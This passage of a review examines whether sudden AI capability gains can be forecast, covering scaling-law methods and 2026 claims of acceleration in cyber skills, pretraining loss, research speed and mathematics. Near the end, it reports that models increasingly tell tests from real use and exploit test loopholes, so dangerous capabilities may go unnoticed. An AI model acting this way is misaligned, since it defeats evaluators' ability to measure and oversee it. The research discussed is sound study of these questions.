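The forecast relies on the earlier formula for exact match, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate is a power law in model size N, so plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N gives a straight line. Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models, fitted the line to those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and extended it to 2.4 billion. They did this for the average success rate and for each question separately, using the loss on the right answer to help with questions that small models rarely solved.

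| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first result, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual rate. On Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent task, the same method was off by 19%. The forecasts also extended only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. That model still failed at least 94% of its attempts on every task.

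On five of eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps cannot explain this. That need has the opposite effect, because progress slows once only the hardest step limits the model.

They suggest instead that a network may contain two procedures for the same task. One works better in small models, but the other improves faster as models grow and eventually overtakes it. A formula based on this idea matches the scores well, but they fitted it after the scores were known, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet predict performance on such tasks.

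PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

### From scale to loss to score

Meta predicted Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge in two steps (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*). It first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from training compute, then converted that loss into accuracy.

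Bhagia and colleagues extended this approach to eight multiple-choice tasks and the OLMo 2 models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with four different amounts of data. For each task, they fitted two formulas:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k · (L − L₀))) + b

L is the loss on the right answers, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. For MMLU, the second formula gives an accuracy of 36% when the loss is 1.0, 48% at 0.8 and 56% at 0.7. At very high loss, accuracy levels off at 26%, close to chance.

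The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. The forecasts for MMLU were off by 0.6 and 0.3 points, but those for ARC Challenge were 10 and 11 points too low. Across all eight tasks, the average error was about four points. Errors were larger for the 32-billion-parameter version. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and amount of training data, without first predicting loss, the average error exceeded 30 points.

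Developers can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust, because forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the largest ladder model's scores fluctuated most between neighbouring checkpoints.

Bhagia and colleagues left the OLMo 2 models out of their main fits but used them to compare several versions of the method. For the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the loss on the right answers with the loss on ordinary web text cut the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9. The same change raised the error from 1.2 points to 3.7 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. A real forecaster would have had to choose between the two losses without knowing which would give the smaller error on each test.

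A third version of the loss also accounted for the wrong options, which help determine accuracy. It was generally more closely related to accuracy, but small errors in predicting it led to large errors in the predicted score. On MMLU, the predicted scores were off by 9 and 10 points.

The accurate MMLU forecasts are for the cloze format. When models had to answer with a letter, the small models scored at chance, so the forecasters could not extrapolate from their scores. During OLMo 2's training, letter scores stayed at chance at first, then rose rapidly, and then climbed steadily. The rapid rise came at the same point on every task, after about 70,000 steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 in the 13-billion one. By then, each had used roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The compute at which the smaller model's scores jumped would therefore have been a good predictor of when the larger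 model's would, although two models are too few to establish a rule.

Bhagia and colleagues predicted the final letter scores on MMLU to within 0.4 points, but they used checkpoints from after the rapid rise. These checkpoints ran up to halfway through the smaller model's training and a quarter of the way through the larger one's.

An accurate forecast for a base model may not apply to the finished model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute under controlled training. But it notes that later stages, such as instruction tuning, can substantially change scores while the compute used for the main training stays the same.

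### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They also went from compute to loss to score, but predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks. The second step used the formula

error rate = ε − k · exp(−γL)

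where L is the loss on a fixed sample of web text and ε, k and γ are constants. From six smaller models, whose combined compute was a twentieth of the target's, they predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the forecast was off by just 0.05% of the actual rate.

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. For HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for the model trained on RedPajama and by about 80% for the other two. If the actual error rate were 30%, a prediction off by 80% would miss by 24 percentage points.

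An average score across tasks is easier to predict than a score on a single task because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the forecast for each of n tasks has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of the average has standard deviation σ/√n. With 17 tasks and σ = 10 points, that is 2.4 points. Correlated errors cancel less, and with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the standard deviation is 7.3 points.

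The 0.05% error was partly luck. The same method was off by 2.9% for models trained on another dataset, RefinedWeb. For RedPajama, the error rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six small models. They had also picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance on them. The main result therefore provides little evidence about whether abilities that small models lack can be predicted.

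An average is also of little use to someone worried about one dangerous skill. If a model's score on one of 17 tasks jumps from 0% to 90%, the average rises by only 5.3 percentage points.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly along an easily extended curve on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or suddenly improved.

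This percentage depends on both the standard and the tasks. Lourie and colleagues looked for scores that form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although Bhagia and colleagues used such curves for their forecasts. The sample also includes many tasks that were too hard for these small models, so the percentage could be higher for larger models.

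Changing the validation text (the held-out text on which researchers measure loss) can reverse a comparison between training collections. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, against loss. Models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, a collection of web pages, but the models trained on C4 seemed to be ahead when it was measured on computer code.

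Suppose two models both answer 50% of the questions correctly, but the first was trained only on web pages and the second on web pages and code. The first model has a loss of 2.9 on web text and 2.4 on code, while the second has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 1.6 on code. If we compare their losses on web text, the second model seems to make better use of what it has learned, because it reaches the same score at a higher loss. The comparison reverses if we use code, because the first model then has the higher loss.

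Researchers may be able to correct for some of these differences. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted loss on one dataset from loss on another, for models with up to about 20 times as much compute. But the rest of the test set-up matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that trained models on C4 and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Scores followed a clean curve in one study and changed direction in the other. The studies differed in model design, question format and number of answer options.

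### Finding the onset by fine-tuning small models

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores at chance. In their survey, Berti and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when a model would first beat chance, using only models that scored no better than chance.

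Their method relies on giving a weak model extra training on the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and more examples move the onset further towards weaker models. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted

performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (ln D)ᵅ + C

where L is the checkpoint's loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of examples and E(D) is the loss at which performance starts to rise. The other letters are constants. They then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the expected onset without fine-tuning.

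Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached much further ahead but concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

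A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. Under the earlier formula, which linked a threshold of 2.2 to a 10-billion-parameter model, an error of 0.1 either way would put the onset anywhere between about 5 and 21 billion parameters. That range is wide for a method that forecasts at most about four times ahead in compute. The method also predicts only when performance starts to rise, not how quickly it will rise afterwards.

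Llama 2's three versions, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

### Forecasting from other tasks

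In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 existing base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and looked for patterns the scores shared. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%.

Within a model family, these factors rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the same compute produces more skill in some families than in others. Plotting a task's scores against the factors can therefore show that families start to improve at similar skill levels, even if they need very different amounts of compute to get there. Du and colleagues found a similar alignment when they plotted scores against loss.

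To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three factors to the score. They usually fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then tested it on 30 stronger ones, including the largest Llama 2 model, which used ten times as much compute as the smallest. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curve to even weaker models, because many models below the usual compute limit already had nearly perfect scores. Their forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts based on training compute.

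Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary held-out test because they could not adjust the formulas to the new results.

However, the formulas can predict how well a new model unscrambles words only if its scores on the common benchmarks are known. A developer who has not yet trained the model would first have to predict those scores, which adds another source of error. The method also needs some models that already do slightly better than chance on the new task. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence that these four abilities do not appear independently of everything else a model can do.

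### Forecasts during a training run

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on 9,504 score curves from 144 training runs and 66 multiple-choice tasks. NeuNeu predicts the rest of a new model's scores from those in the first 20% of its training and from the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 words of ordinary text.

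NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that Hu, Pan and colleagues fitted separately to each task. NeuNeu was trained on data from models with up to 1 billion parameters, but it also worked on models with up to 12 billion and on one with a different kind of architecture. Its predicted ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. In 76.6% of comparisons between two training runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the better score.

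The comparison with the S-shaped curves gives each method an advantage. Hu, Pan and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but not the new model's early scores. A version of NeuNeu that used only early scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Their main comparison also omits the simplest baseline, which is to repeat the latest score. Because NeuNeu needs data from a fifth of the training run, it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

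Howe used a signal from inside the network to predict when induction would appear. Induction is the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, after "A B … A", the model predicts "B". Researchers already knew that networks first develop a component that looks back at the previous token, and that induction builds on it.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the strength of the earlier component passed a fixed level. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the networks learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median gap between alarm and induction was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time before induction appeared.

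A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation as the internal signal, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in some runs it triggered after the skill had appeared. Only the internal signal gave time to react, so a high correlation alone does not show that a forecast is useful.

Howe then used half of the runs to develop a forecast that the skill would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, it was also correct for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs with a new language. The alarm added information about each run, because the forecast interval was 300 steps wide while the skill's arrival varied by 1,750 steps among the original runs.

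The fixed delay worked only while training speed stayed similar. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step, more than doubled the delay. Howe found that the alarm came after about 84% of the time it took the skill to arrive, and a rule based on this proportion was correct in all five new runs.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not develop induction, either because the text contained no repeated passages or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. But in another language, where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, it went off in all ten networks that could not develop the skill. Combining the internal signal with early signs of the behaviour removed these false alarms, and the median lead in that language was 1,900 steps.

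These forecasts are well tested, but they cover only one simple skill in tiny networks. Howe found that the earlier component also formed first in public models with up to about a billion parameters, but there are too few runs of such models to test the timing. Nobody knows of a comparable early component for most abilities that worry safety researchers. Developers of the largest models also train only one at a time and have no versions in which the ability cannot form, so they could not measure false alarms in the same way.

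### The same capability under two standards

In each row below, the verdict on the same capability or benchmark changes with the answer format, the evidence, the test set-up or the required lead time.

| Capability | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters | In the cloze format, from small models: 0.6 points off | With letter answers, from the same small models: all of them score at chance |
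| HellaSwag score | From the loss on its right answers, with 16 small models: 1 to 2 points off | From the loss on web text, with six small models: error rate off by 26 to 82% |
| CommonsenseQA score | In one study's set-up: a clean curve | In another study's set-up: scores change direction |
| Start of improvement on GSM8K | From fine-tuned models with about a quarter of the compute: within 0.1 of the true loss | From the same models without fine-tuning: scores near zero |
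| Unscrambling words | From the model's scores on other benchmarks: accurate | From training compute across model families: much larger errors |
| Start of induction in a two-layer network | From an internal signal: about 975 steps ahead | From training loss, if a warning must come hundreds of steps ahead: only about 50 steps |

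## What recent claims of surprising progress show

The claims of 2022 mostly compared models of the same design but different sizes, while most of the claims that drew attention in 2026 compare one release with the next. GPT-3's eight versions had the same design and amount of training text, so differences in their scores came from size or luck. Successive flagship models may also differ in data, tools, reasoning time, and the amount of reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. When a company doesn't disclose training compute, analysts usually plot scores against release date instead. These plots have few points because a company releases only a handful of flagship models a year.

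A claim of surprising progress can refer to a jump, a trend break or a missed forecast. After a jump, later releases improve from the new level at the old pace, whereas a trend break changes the pace. A missed forecast is a result outside the range someone predicted, and it can happen without a jump or a trend break.

Jumps and trend breaks are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a capability index stands at 150 and has been rising by 15 points a year. It then either jumps by 10 points or starts rising twice as fast:

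| Months after the change | Old trend | Jump of 10 points | Break to 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 160 | 150 |
| 4 | 155 | 165 | 160 |
| 8 | 160 | 170 | 170 |
| 12 | 165 | 175 | 180 |
| 24 | 180 | 190 | 210 |

The two give the same score after eight months and differ by only five points after a year, a gap that a few noisy releases could easily hide. A forecaster who had predicted a score of 160 to 175 for the twelfth month would have predicted the jump correctly but been wrong about the break.

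Faster progress can also last for months and still turn out to be a one-time jump. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons grew faster for a while because developers were rapidly raising the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) to the level they already used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Once RL compute had caught up, growth would return to its old pace, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the earlier trend.

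Whether a trend seems to have changed also depends on how the data are plotted. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the yearly growth factor rises from 3.2 in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

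On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. Anthropic said the model showed a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two skills separately.

Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, then compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but the trend was little more than a year old. The lead is also much shorter than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

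Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks were also close to saturated, so they could not show how far ahead the April version was.

A scoring threshold does not explain Mythos Preview's lead. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks behind that lead, gives credit only if the model gets the target to run code of the attacker's choice. But Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitBench, which awards partial credit on a 16-step ladder, and on simulated network attacks where testers count the steps completed. The index's logistic formula also allows for the fact that percentage scores rise unevenly.

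Thresholds help explain why Claude Mythos Preview seemed so much more dangerous. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles that involve retrieving hidden text) and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The formula pᴸ, the chance of completing L steps that each succeed with probability p, predicts this pattern because a small gain per step compounds over a long attack. The pattern could also arise partly because models were already solving most of the easier puzzles. On a simulated network called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time, so these failures don't show that the other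 models had no chance of success.

Commentators who seem to disagree about Mythos Preview may therefore both be right. The blog post *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier releases, but that it crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became frightening. *5 Takes on Mythos* similarly describes "a dangerous threshold effect". There had also been some warning, since models already had sophisticated hacking skills in 2025 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

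The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no unsaturated public benchmark measures this ability. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws. The count would have risen just as far without a better model if the organisations had searched 3.6 times as much and found flaws at the same rate.

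Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. To settle this, testers would have to give older and newer models the same code and budget.

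### Pretraining loss that falls seven times faster

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

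*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

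Loss is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the bend. The change is also larger than it looks. If loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, a fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability of the correct token by 17%. For a 20-token passage, the probability rises 23-fold, compared with 1.6-fold after a fall of 0.022. Under an ordinary scaling law, the loss would have fallen more slowly as compute grew steadily.

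The leading rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. This fits the evidence in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from early 2025, so part of the fall in loss in 2026 only brought newer models to a level that OpenAI had already reached.

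The flat years also inflate the ratio. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before 2026, the same recent progress would be about three times as fast as before, instead of seven. Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), supports this point. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

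The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that perhaps nobody corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but would not by itself create a bend in 2026. Measuring the same models on several kinds of text would be a better check.

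Combined capability indexes, including Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no trend break at that time. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, which is that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a written chain of reasoning. This skill raises scores on the indexes, but pretraining loss does not measure it. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

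There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining loss has broken from its earlier trend, but the break may not last, and it does not establish a break in what the models can do. The loss curve is also little help in forecasting particular abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

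METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

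The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

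Even a reliable figure for the index would not settle whether the pace changed just once and permanently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a jump at the release of Mythos combined with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but this combination is harder to rule out with so few models.

The cause is also in dispute. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. By that estimate, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 plus 20% of the extra 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

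In a comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's recent acceleration may be the delayed effect of large-scale RL rather than a result of AI assistance with research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the overall pace should by now be about four times the original, but each company seems to have had only one doubling. If the RL explanation is right, the pace should level off, whereas research assistance from ever better models should keep raising it.

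Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows how hard it is to isolate one cause of acceleration. Three of its four measures accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared, but within those months developers used more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and got more compute at test time. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, so a trend break in one test set-up may be absent in another.

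By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

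In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could account for much of the gains while the pace stays the same if progress from other sources has become harder. METR and Google DeepMind do not necessarily disagree about how much AI speeds up research either, since they studied different companies with different indexes. At 1.1, the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's speed-up would hardly be significant either.

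These figures all come mainly from tasks with clear right answers. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, uses automatic tests to check code changes. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed these tests. Progress on such tests can therefore be faster than progress on usable work.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

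A famous open problem is like a test with one question, scored by exact match. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed with the company's model Claude. The score on that test had been zero for 167 years, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

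Other measures had been rising. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, one of which was an index of mathematics benchmarks. These are only indirect signs, because Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented student can find in a few hours, while an open problem may have no proof within anyone's reach.

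The results of the preceding weeks were a more direct warning. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) reports that they also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. After these results, another major proof was much less surprising in mid-November than it would have been in September, although they did little to indicate which problem would be solved next.

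A gradual gain in skill can produce such a change because a computer can check proofs. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a developer makes K attempts. The chance of at least one proof is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success (p) and there are 10,000 attempts (K), the chance of at least one success is about 10%. Making either p or K ten times as large raises that chance to 63%, and doing both raises it above 99.9%. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but real attempts can share a blind spot or build on one another's partial results. Still, it shows how better models and larger budgets can together turn a search that is unlikely to succeed into one that almost certainly will.

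The all-or-nothing score therefore explains why the solution of any one problem looks abrupt, but not why several old problems were solved within two months. Something must have raised the chance of success on each of them at about the same time. Better models, more compute and more attempts are plausible causes.

Human help also complicates the comparison with earlier models. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result shows what an expert and a model could do together, and an earlier model might not have had such a partner. Published successes also leave out the problems on which models failed. To measure progress, researchers could choose open problems in advance, record every attempt and its cost, and give credit for computer-checked intermediate results.

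### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters now often predict METR's time horizons because these have followed a fairly regular trend. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, METR predicted that the time horizon of the best models would double every seven months. Four 2025 models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted horizons one to three months early. At that doubling rate, they could handle tasks 10 to 35% longer than predicted. Each miss is small, but four in the same direction suggest the predicted growth was somewhat too slow.

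*I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses the range one forecaster recorded for AI time horizons at the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster allowed for a possible acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February.

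Twelve hours was still below the whole middle part of the range, so the forecast had not yet failed. It looked too low because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. At seven months per doubling, 20 hours at the end of the year corresponds to about 7 hours in February, so Opus 4.6 was five or six months ahead of the old trend. If growth had only continued at the old pace from there, the time horizon would have been about 34 hours at the end of the year, well above the median but still within the forecaster's range.

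The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. The forecaster warns against taking it literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take people. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places the result within the confidence interval of the existing trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

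Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon could rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and appear to break the trend while underlying skill improved steadily.

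Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, are harder to check. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey of experts, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median forecast for the automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. These revisions show that progress surprised many experts, but not that it was sudden, since steady progress would also surprise anyone who had expected less.

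Changing the wording of a question can shift these estimates by 10 to 15 years, but different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The field also has few forecasts whose dates have passed, so nobody can show that one camp has usually been right.

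Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as improving rapidly but unevenly, and they do not treat sudden emergence as the normal course of progress. They use "emerging risks" to mean risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, however quickly those risks appear. They say the future pace is hard to predict, and that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

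They also explain how a capability can surprise people without having jumped. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until people are already using the model. Its discovery would look sudden even if the capability had grown over several releases.

### Thresholds in safety policies

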